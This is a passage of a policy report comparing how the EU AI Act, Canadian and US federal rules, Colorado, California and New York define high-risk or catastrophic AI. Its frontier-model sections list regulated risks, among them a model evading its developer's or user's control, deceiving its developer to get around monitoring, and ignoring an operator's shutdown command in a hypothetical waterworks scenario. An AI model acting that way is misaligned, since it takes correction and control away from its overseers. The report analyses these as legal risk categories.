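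The Commission reviews the list every year. It can remove a use if that use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it would not reduce the overall level of protection.

### What affected people can do

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. They have to describe who is likely to be affected, how those people could be harmed, how humans will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The duty applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that score people's credit or price life and health insurance. A city council that bought the CV-ranking tool would have to carry out the assessment, but the retailer would not, even though the tool ranks its 400 applicants in the same way.

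The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups in the impact assessment, but Article 27 doesn't require it. Since the omnibus, deployers can reuse parts of an assessment made under data-protection law. This avoids duplicate work, but it could mean poor coverage of harms that have little to do with data, such as eight weeks without an income. The deployer makes the assessment after the provider has classified the system, so the people it describes have no say in that classification.

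Under Article 86, a person subject to a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. An applicant whom the tool ranked 312th could use this right to learn that the recruiter never opened her CV, but not to make the retailer reconsider her.

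The right to an explanation of a decision is weakest for people whom an employer never considered. The European Commission classifies software for targeting job advertisements as high-risk because it influences who hears about a vacancy. A 58-year-old who never sees the advertisement has no decision to ask about and probably doesn't know the job exists.

The right to an explanation also depends on the high-risk label. If the software company wrongly exempts its CV database, the retailer doesn't have to tell applicants about it or explain its effect on them. But an applicant can't challenge the exemption without knowing about the software. She could search the EU database if she guessed the product's name. Data-protection law gives her a separate right to information about fully automated decisions, but this would be of little use if a recruiter made the final choice.

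Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to the national authority. The complaint could lead the authority to examine the CV database and overrule the company, and it could later serve as evidence under Article 7. Public bodies that enforce equality law can get, through the same authority, any documentation created under the Act that they need for their work. This appears to include a provider's reasons for exempting its own system. For an applicant who suspects discrimination, persuading an equality body to request those reasons may be the most realistic way to influence whether the system is labelled high-risk.

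### The postponement

The rules for uses listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In the omnibus, the European Parliament and Council postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. They also postponed the rules for products under Annex I by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The main reason was that companies did not have the technical standards they were supposed to follow. A provider that meets an official European standard can presume that it has met the corresponding legal requirement. The Commission asked two European standards bodies to write the standards in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. Many countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

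Without standards, the maker of the CV-ranking tool might pay for a year of testing and then learn that it had used the wrong method. Small companies would find this hardest to afford. National authorities might also judge the same tool differently. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date was not worth the likely increase in costs.

These are good reasons to delay the testing requirements, but they are weaker for some of the other duties that legislators postponed. The retailer can tell applicants that software ranked their CVs without waiting for a technical standard, and the software company can write down why it thinks its database is exempt. Parliament and the Council could have let these simpler duties start in 2026, but they delayed classification, testing and deployers' duties together. As a result, the right to an explanation probably has little practical use before December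 2027 either.

The delay could also make more systems exempt from the rules. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can go on selling the same model. If the software company makes its first sale in November 2027, it could still offer an unchanged version to new employers in 2032 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Many AI products change too often to benefit for long, but a company might put off a significant improvement, such as a redesign that reduces bias, because the system would then have to meet all the requirements.

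This exemption is temporary for high-risk systems meant for public authorities. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same. A benefits agency that started using a fraud-flagging tool in 2026 could therefore run it for about four years before the high-risk duties applied.

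## Decision-based rules in Canada, US federal agencies and Colorado

The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses, while three North American rules start more generally from decisions about a person, such as whether someone gets a benefit, a job or a home. The Canadian and US federal rules cover the government's own software, and Colorado's covers anyone doing business in the state. All three rely mostly on self-assessment, as the AI Act does with providers. Unlike a software company, a government department exists to serve the people whose losses the definition counts, but it has to pay for extra testing and staff if it applies the high-risk label.

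### Canada's questionnaire

A Canadian federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses software to make or support an administrative decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision as any decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The requirement depends on the decision, not on whether the software learns from data, so Robodebt's averaging would probably have needed an assessment.

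The current version, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains, has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
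| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The impact questions focus strongly on people, covering rights, dignity, health and economic interests, how long the effects of a decision last, and whether anyone can reverse it. But they account for less than a third of the points, slightly fewer than the questions about data. A system with every point for impact and decision, and none elsewhere, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which puts it in the second-lowest of four levels. Any real system would also score points in other areas, but even the worst possible effect on people isn't enough by itself to put a system in the top two levels.

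| Level | Official description | Score | Peer review | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | little to no impact | 0–25% | no | the system |
| II | moderate impact | 26–50% | yes | the system |
| III | high impact | 51–75% | yes | a human |
| IV | very high impact | 76–100% | yes | a human |

The last column follows the April 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which makes the assessment mandatory. At every level, departments must consult their lawyers, test the system, monitor its results and give people a way to challenge decisions. In its guide to peer review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) recommends but does not require including people from affected groups in consultations where possible.

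### Scoring a benefits tool

The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points. If a department earns at least 80% of them, it deducts 15% from the raw impact score. With *R* for the raw score and *M* for the mitigation score, the final percentage is:

- *R* ÷ 169, if *M* is below 61.6;
- 0.85 × *R* ÷ 169, if *M* is 61.6 or more.

Suppose a department wants software to review 100,000 benefit claims a year and suspend the doubtful ones. The department gives the software 14 points for project, 9 for system, 8 for algorithm, 8 for decision, 29 for impact and 27 for data, for a raw score of 95.

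| Version of the assessment | Raw score | Mitigation score | Final score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 95 | 61 | 56% | III |
| One more mitigation point | 95 | 62 | 48% | II |
| First draft, with several answers unknown | 83 | 61 | 49% | II |

The extra point in the second version might come from documenting a procedure that the department already follows. At level III, an official must make the final decision on every claim, while at level II the software can decide alone. At ten minutes each, 100,000 claims take officials nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten full-time jobs. The extra mitigation point therefore saves the department about ten salaries, but it doesn't reduce the loss to a claimant whose payments stop by mistake.

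The deduction can move any system with a raw score between 51% and about 58% from level III to level II, and any level IV system with a raw score below about 88% to level III. A department that has checked its data and set up a working appeal process deserves some credit, because it has made harm less likely. But consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that consulted nobody could still earn 67 points (87%) and receive the full deduction.

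The third version of the assessment is more worrying because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. Suppose the invented department has never studied how its software performs for people with disabilities, or how long a wrongly suspended claimant would wait for payment. If the true answers would have added 12 points, the tool is rated one level lower because the department doesn't know them. This instruction goes against NIST's warning that unmeasured risk is not low risk. Requiring the highest-scoring option instead would give departments a reason to find the answers.

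### How Canadian departments score themselves

A department completes the questionnaire when it begins designing a system and again before the system goes live, then publishes the result. The department chooses the answers, although the Secretariat oversees compliance.

One published example, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool in Employment Insurance, shows how little an answer may reveal. Asked on the form how it will keep the system to its stated purpose, the department replies that it will strictly follow the Treasury Board's guidelines and go through the approval process, which includes the form itself. More usefully, it adds that agents will check a random selection of claims for which the model predicts no change in benefit. Unlike appeals, these checks can find mistakes that nobody complains about.

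There appears to be no systematic study of whether departments score themselves accurately. Outsiders can read the published answers, but they would need access to the system and its data to tell whether an impact that scored two points should have scored four. The questions and scoring have also changed over the years, so two similar systems may have different levels because their departments assessed them in different years. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the team in charge calls the assessment a work in progress.

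Some systems never go through the assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2021) limited the directive to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, and excluded national security systems. A benefits tool that a department bought in March 2020 could therefore go without a score, no matter how many claimants it affected.

### "High-impact AI" in US federal agencies

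US agencies do not calculate a score. In memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, OMB, the White House budget office that oversees federal agencies, defined high-impact AI as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for certain decisions or actions. These are ones with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes;
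- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including valuable property and classified information.

Most of this is person-centred, though the last item protects the government itself. OMB also lists uses it presumes to be high-impact, including deciding who gets benefits, detecting fraud against government services, assessing the risk a suspect poses and screening job applicants. This presumption also covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, which makes it weaker than it looks. An agency can argue that its investigators base their decisions on the evidence they gather and that its fraud detector only tells them where to look, although a claimant whose payments stop the day the software flags her would disagree.

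High-impact systems need testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained operators, human oversight, a route for appeals and a way for the public to give feedback. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. Agencies had one year, until 3 April 2026, to meet these requirements or stop using the system.

OMB's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a US version of Robodebt would not have to meet any of the required practices. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the practices, although OMB encourages these agencies to follow them.

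### Who decides and who can waive

An official at the agency decides whether a system is high-impact. If the system falls into a category presumed to be high-impact but the official thinks it does not meet the definition, the official must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the decision. OMB can ask to see the explanation, and agencies must publish a summary of each such decision.

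The chief AI officer can waive any required practice for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. Small, short pilots are exempt without a waiver if the officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out of a pilot "when possible".

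The same officer is responsible for promoting AI in the agency. OMB also encourages agencies to let officials accountable for a programme's results accept the risks of its AI. This has some merit because such an official knows the programme and will have to deal with the consequences of a failure. But the official also has a backlog to clear, and a tool not classified as high-impact can start clearing it sooner.

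Agencies have hardly used waivers. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, a trade-press survey of 28 agencies, found one in use, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for a document search tool that the Department of Energy did not consider high-impact. An agency has little need for a waiver if it can decide that its system is not high-impact.

### What the inventories show

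Most US federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. The 2025 lists contain 3,611 uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank study of the lists, counts 445 high-impact uses, or 12.3%. In 2024, agencies flagged 351 uses, or 16.5%, under the Biden administration's labels "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting". The share fell partly because NASA added hundreds of research projects to its list.

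Agencies differ enormously. The shares below come from FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*:

| Agency | Uses reported for 2025 | High-impact |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | about 240 | 23% |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | 447 | 2 uses |
| NASA | 425 | 1 use |

NASA has a plausible explanation, since most of its AI is still in research. HHS's list is harder to explain, and the agency did not answer FedScoop's questions. None of the four uses it flagged in 2024 was on its high-impact list a year later. One of the four was a tool that extracts information about the parents of children separated from their families at the border. HHS reasoned that the tool only extracts key facts from notices and is not a principal basis for a decision. But if the tool misreads a parent's details, the people trying to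 reunite the family start with the wrong facts.

Another of the four tools sorted reports about the safety of children who had left the department's care. HHS received hundreds of these reports a day and did not have enough staff to read them. In 2024, the department wrote that AI would recommend which reports to deal with first. A very similar entry for 2025 lists extracting data and checking that forms are complete, but not prioritizing reports. If HHS removed the ranking feature, it had a good reason to remove the label. If it only changed the description, the tool could still rank a report about a child in danger last, and nobody is required to test it.

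Across the US government, agencies reported 110 AI uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact but that they had decided were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings matched entries from the two years by agency and name, and found that 175 uses had kept a strict label, 32 had lost it and 8 had gained one. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Nine of the downgraded uses were law-enforcement tools at the Justice Department.

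These figures do not prove that agencies are under-classifying their systems. Under the earlier rules, AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome could count, so some downgrades follow from a narrower test. Some of the old labels were also too cautious. The Department of Energy had marked Microsoft's Copilot office assistant as high-impact at one laboratory but later reversed that decision. Measuring under-classification would require an independent reviewer to regrade a sample of unlabelled systems, and nobody seems to have done so. In the lists, agencies often rely on "principal basis" and rarely give enough detail for a reader to judge whether they are right. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

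### Missed deadlines and missing entries

Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the required information about safeguards. But as the April 2026 deadline arrived, the Department of Veterans Affairs completed the entries for its 90 deployed high-impact systems and withdrew four others from use, so the label seems to have worked there as OMB intended.

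Homeland Security did not update its list until July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several changes that reduced the department's duties. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and deleted previously published information about safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) reclassified its licence-plate tracking tool as a pilot, although it had been in operation since September 2025. But the department also upgraded one screening tool to high-impact, and ICE retired a program that had been used since 2019 to score immigrants from one to five by how likely they were to abscond.

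*DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that Homeland Security and ICE have not met even the Trump administration's minimal standards. Agencies can also legally leave some AI uses off their public lists. At the US tax agency, 65 of 126 active uses were too sensitive for the public list or exempt as research, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that GAO also found the Small Business Administration had published no list from 2021 through 2024.

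### Job applicants and the independent reviewer

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised other agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact. Pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, but OPM argued that the AI is not a principal basis for the decision if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result, because the official's review then supplies the justification. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) quotes OPM's chief information officer as saying that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating every use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

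That complaint is fair for software that drafts job announcements, but much less convincing for software that ranks people. The hypothetical retailer's recruiter may have reviewed the top 40 CVs independently, but OPM's argument cannot apply to the other 360 applicants, because nobody reviewed them. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called this part of the memo its "most striking example" of a tool that can shape an outcome without the safeguards. OPM itself reminds agencies that the label doesn't forbid them to use a tool.

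The argument also assumes that agencies have enough people to review what the tools produce. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture no longer thinks they do. An agency that has lost staff has more reason to buy a ranking tool and less time to check its output. The promise of human review keeps the tool out of the high-impact category whether or not the agency has the staff to carry it out.

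### Colorado's 2024 Act

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI in consequential decisions. A system was high-risk if it made such a decision or was a substantial factor in one. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects people because of characteristics such as race, sex or age. Deployers also had to assess the system's impact, which meant looking for discriminatory patterns before anyone complained.

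Colorado's act never took effect. According to *Colorado Act Legislation*, a summary by the law firm Taft, critics expected significant costs for any company with employees or customers in Colorado, and many in the technology industry warned that firms would avoid the state. A company could also object that "reasonable care" is hard to plan for. It would have to pay for assessments, even of tools that had never hurt anyone, without knowing how much testing a court would later consider enough.

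In December 2025, President Trump singled out the Colorado Act as "excessive State regulation" in an executive order on state AI laws (Holland & Knight, 2026). In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court, arguing that the Act was unconstitutional, and the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* reports that the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then confirmed that he would not enforce the Act that summer.

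Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May and passed it on 12 May, with one vote against it in the Senate, and the governor signed it two days later. It is due to apply from 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit was still pending and could delay it. It isn't clear whether xAI has pursued the case since then. Its lawsuit challenged the repealed law, so it would presumably need new arguments against the replacement, which omits the duty to prevent discrimination.

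### What "materially influence" means

The new law has no "high-risk" category, but it still has a label that brings duties. It applies to automated decision-making technology that companies use to "materially influence" a consequential decision about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. In Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the phrase has two parts, and a system must meet both:

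1. The output is more than a trivial factor in the decision.
2. The output affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people, or by otherwise meaningfully changing how someone makes the decision.

This is a much lower threshold than "a principal basis". If the retailer were in Denver, its CV-ranking tool would almost certainly meet it, even though a recruiter makes the final choice. A federal agency in the same city could follow OPM's advice and use the same tool without labelling it high-impact. The Colorado law doesn't cover software that only organises the CVs for a human reader, as long as it produces no score, ranking or other inference that influences the result.

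A covered deployer has three main duties towards the people it decides about:

- **Notice.** It must tell people that it uses the technology. A prominent public posting is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's part in it.
- **Correction.** It must explain how to correct inaccurate personal data. This does not extend to opinions, predictions or scores.
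- **Human review.** On request, someone with the power to change the decision must look at the evidence again without defaulting to the software's output. The deployer has to offer this only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

### What an individual complaint can fix

Suppose the tool ranks people lower if they have taken several years off work to care for children. A mother of two comes 312th out of 400. The retailer hires ten people and sends the other 390 a description of how it used the software. She checks her record and finds that every date is right. Her score hurt her, and she has no right to correct it. She can ask for a human review, and a fair reviewer may agree that she belonged in the top 40, but the retailer may have filled the jobs by then.

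If 20 of the 390 ask for a review, none of the reviewers' findings obliges the retailer to check whether the tool disadvantages mothers in general. Under the 2024 Act, the retailer and the software company would both have had to take reasonable care to find and prevent such a pattern, because most people who take these breaks are women. The best consumer argument against the new law is that each applicant sees only her own rejection, while discrimination by software usually shows up only when somebody compares hundreds of rejections.

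Supporters of the new law can answer that rejected applicants will now learn that software ranked them, which most never did before. They can also sue under discrimination law, which remains in force, and the new law sets out how to divide fault between developer and deployer. A modest right that starts in 2027 may be better than a stronger one that the state had already agreed not to enforce. But the developer has to describe only the tool's intended uses, types of training data and known limitations, so a developer that never tests for a gap between men and women has no known gap to disclose.

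### The exclusion for fraud prevention

Colorado's definition of a consequential decision excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology. The clause then lists identity checks, monitoring and reporting "required under state or federal law", and it is unclear whether that phrase limits the whole exclusion or only the end of it. If it limits only the end, a claimant whom software wrongly flags as a fraudster gets no notice, correction or human review under this law. These are the protections that parents in the Dutch childcare scandal most needed.

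OMB, by contrast, put fraud detection on its list of presumed high-impact uses. Colorado's legislators may have worried that explanations would teach fraudsters how to evade the software, but they addressed that problem in another clause, which lets companies withhold anything that would compromise a fraud-prevention programme required by law. The state could therefore have kept the methods secret and still let an innocent claimant ask for a person to review her bank statements.

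### The cost of getting the label wrong

In Colorado, as in Canada and the federal agencies, the organisation that would bear the cost of the duties initially decides whether they apply. A company that says its tool only summarises applications avoids the notices and the reviews. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, he must first give the company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible, according to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law gives individuals no new right to sue.

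Suppose the Denver retailer would spend $40,000 a year on notices and reviews. If it wrongly decides that the law doesn't cover its tool, and the attorney general finds out after two years, it may be able to comply within 60 days and pay no penalty. It would then have saved the $80,000 it would have spent had it applied the label from the start. A company that does apply the label can still limit its spending, because it makes the first judgement about how much human review is commercially reasonable. The more applicants the software rejects, the more it costs to review them all, and the easier it is for the retailer to argue that it shouldn't have to.

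## Laws on catastrophic and systemic risk in California, New York and the EU

Colorado's law applies when software influences a decision about one person. California's SB 53 covers the most capable AI models and defines risk in terms of catastrophe. New York has adopted almost the same definition, and a bill in Congress would do so nationally. The EU's AI Act uses a broader category, systemic risk, that also includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

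### California's definition, clause by clause

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. In AGORA's text of the law, a danger has to meet all of these conditions to be a catastrophic risk:

1. It is "foreseeable and material". The law sets no minimum probability.
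2. A developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm. The model need not be the only cause.
3. More than 50 people would die or be seriously injured, or the damage to property would exceed $1 billion. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count.
4. The harm would come from a single incident.
5. In that incident, the model would do something on a short list.

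The list has three entries:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, such as a chemistry textbook. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government, regardless of how many people it might kill. The third is risk of harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

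### What developers must publish and report

This law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that its developer trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

In California, every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, covering such things as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply and how they use outside assessors. They must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks with each model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

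The law does not specify how safe a model has to be. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version, the bill prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. That is still true of the final law, so a company could comply by publishing an undemanding framework and following it.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger. This duty covers more than catastrophes. A developer must report losing control of a model if one person is injured as a result. It must also report when a model deceives it to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from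 public records requests, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary every year.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that is 0.2% of a year's sales. The penalty clause names only large developers, so it isn't clear what would happen to a smaller one that failed to report an incident.

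### How New York moved towards California's text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It dealt with "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarises as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers had to describe their precautions and, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953*, have safeguards to ensure that releasing a model did not create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

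Governor Kathy Hochul objected that New York's RAISE bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. Legislative leaders strengthened her proposal before she signed the Act in December 2025, on the understanding that they would amend it, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

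The New York State Senate (2026) printed the amendment in January. Its definition of catastrophic risk matches California's almost word for word, including the single-incident condition and the list of conduct. The casualty threshold therefore fell from 100 to just over 50, which makes the definition broader in that respect. But the duty to prevent unreasonable risk disappeared, and developers now have to publish a framework and follow it, as in California. The two laws still differ in several ways:

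| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration | none | large developers file a statement naming their main owners and share the regulator's costs |
| Power to add reporting duties | none; a state department recommends changes to some definitions | an office in the Department of Financial Services can adopt rules |
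| Staff who report dangers | the law forbids retaliation | no provision of its own |
| University research | no broad exemption | exempt |

New York may restore part of what it removed. A May 2026 bill in the state Senate would require the regulator to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk".

### Bills in Congress

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats, has the same casualty and property thresholds. It keeps the single-incident condition and adds cyber weapons to the list. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. The largest developers would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess their safeguards.

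Unlike the state laws, the bill sets a standard for how safe a model should be, requiring that its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard compares total benefits with total risk, regardless of who receives the benefits and who bears the risk. The developer and its customers might receive most of the benefits, while the people who would die in an attack may never have used the model.

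The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. It would also override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, but leave consumer protection and the protection of minors to the states. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed the bill pending in a House committee in September 2026. That month, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and also override state laws. Neither appears to have passed by early December, so California's law remains in force and New York's is due to start in January.

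### The EU's definition of systemic risk

The EU's Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, draws three essential characteristics of systemic risk from the AI Act's definition. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the products and services that rely on the model. The Act sets no casualty threshold for systemic risk and does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

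The harm can be to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission puts some weight on rights. In a press release quoted in ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, it mentioned "risks to fundamental rights and safety" before weapons and loss of control.

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned in July 2025 that this threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, although they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. Their suggestions included raising the threshold and giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption. They also wanted the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities. The duties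 would then be less likely to cover discrimination and other harms that simpler models can also cause.

### The four specified risks and all the others

The Code is voluntary, but a provider can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Every signatory has to assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model;
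- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The provider lists other risks that its model might create, analyses them and decides which are systemic. It must consider a wide range of examples, including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health and sexual images of people who did not consent. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories are expected to go through this process for each major decision, such as releasing a model.

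Suppose a provider lists discrimination as a possible risk because its new model might treat women unfairly when employers use it to rank job applicants. The provider then asks whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, and finds that a much smaller model from three years earlier ranks women just as unfairly. It can reasonably conclude that the risk isn't systemic and assess it no further. It could not exclude biological weapons in this way, because the Code specifies them in advance.

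The Code requires the provider to define measurable tiers of risk, based on the model's capabilities, for the four specified risks. If the provider keeps discrimination on the list, it can use other criteria for that risk when tiers don't suit. For all five risks, it commits not to release the model unless it judges the risk acceptable, a commitment that California's law does not require.

Providers must therefore consider questions based on the broad definition, but only the four specified risks are sure to get a full assessment. A provider whose model is used in thousands of public offices would find it harder to dismiss discrimination, since under the Code wide reach can make a risk systemic. It is unclear how often signatories have identified a fifth risk. The Code suggests interviews and surveys with the public as one way to gather information, but providers can choose other methods,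 and affected people have no right to add a risk to the list.

### Three invented events

These definitions look ahead, so the question for each event is whether a developer would have had to consider the risk beforehand.

In a hypothetical case, a waterworks lets an AI agent built on a frontier model control its chlorine supply. The agent misreads a sensor and releases gas, seriously injuring 60 people nearby. This single incident has more than 50 victims, but it probably falls outside the California and New York definitions. The agent did not help with a weapon or escape anyone's control, and a human who made the same mistake would probably not have committed assault, which normally requires intent. If the agent had ignored an operator's command to close the valve, the same injuries could count because it would have evaded its user's control.

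The EU's definition could cover the original accident, particularly if hundreds of other waterworks used the model and might have the same problem. The accident would be one of the Code's specified risks only if people had lost control of the model. The AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses would probably cover the waterworks system too, since the list includes systems responsible for the safety of water supplies.

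If a chatbot wrongly told users that they could safely combine two common medicines, and 60 people in different towns died over a year, the California and New York laws would apparently treat the deaths as 60 incidents with one death each. Neither law defines "incident" by itself, so a lawyer could argue that one faulty update caused a single incident with 60 victims. Even if that argument succeeded, bad medical advice isn't on the laws' list of conduct.

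Only the single-incident condition would be in dispute if unsupervised AI agents launched separate cyberattacks on 60 hospitals during the year and one patient died at each. The conduct would be on the list and total deaths would exceed 50, but the developer could still say that no single incident came close to the threshold.

The EU's definition fits the medicine deaths better because it includes public health and doesn't require the deaths to happen together. But the provider could answer that less capable chatbots also give bad medical advice.

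**An agency wrongly denies benefits to 100,000 people.** It uses a frontier model to read applications, and each person loses $3,000. The total loss of $300 million is well below the property threshold. If each person lost $12,000, the total would be $1.2 billion, which is above the threshold, and a lawyer might argue that a benefit is intangible property. But the model would still have done nothing on the list, and the agency would have made 100,000 separate decisions.

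In the EU, this harm affects fundamental rights on a large scale. But it is hard to call it specific to the most advanced models, because Australia's Robodebt scheme did something similar with simple arithmetic. The AI Act deals with it mainly through its list of high-risk uses, which covers benefits software whatever model it uses.

| Event | Catastrophic risk in California and New York | Systemic risk in the EU | Specified in the EU's Code |
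|---|---|---|---|
| One accident injures 60 | probably not, unless the model evaded control | possibly | only if people lost control |
| 60 separate deaths | no | possibly | no |
| 100,000 wrongful denials | no | doubtful | no |

### Reasons for a high threshold

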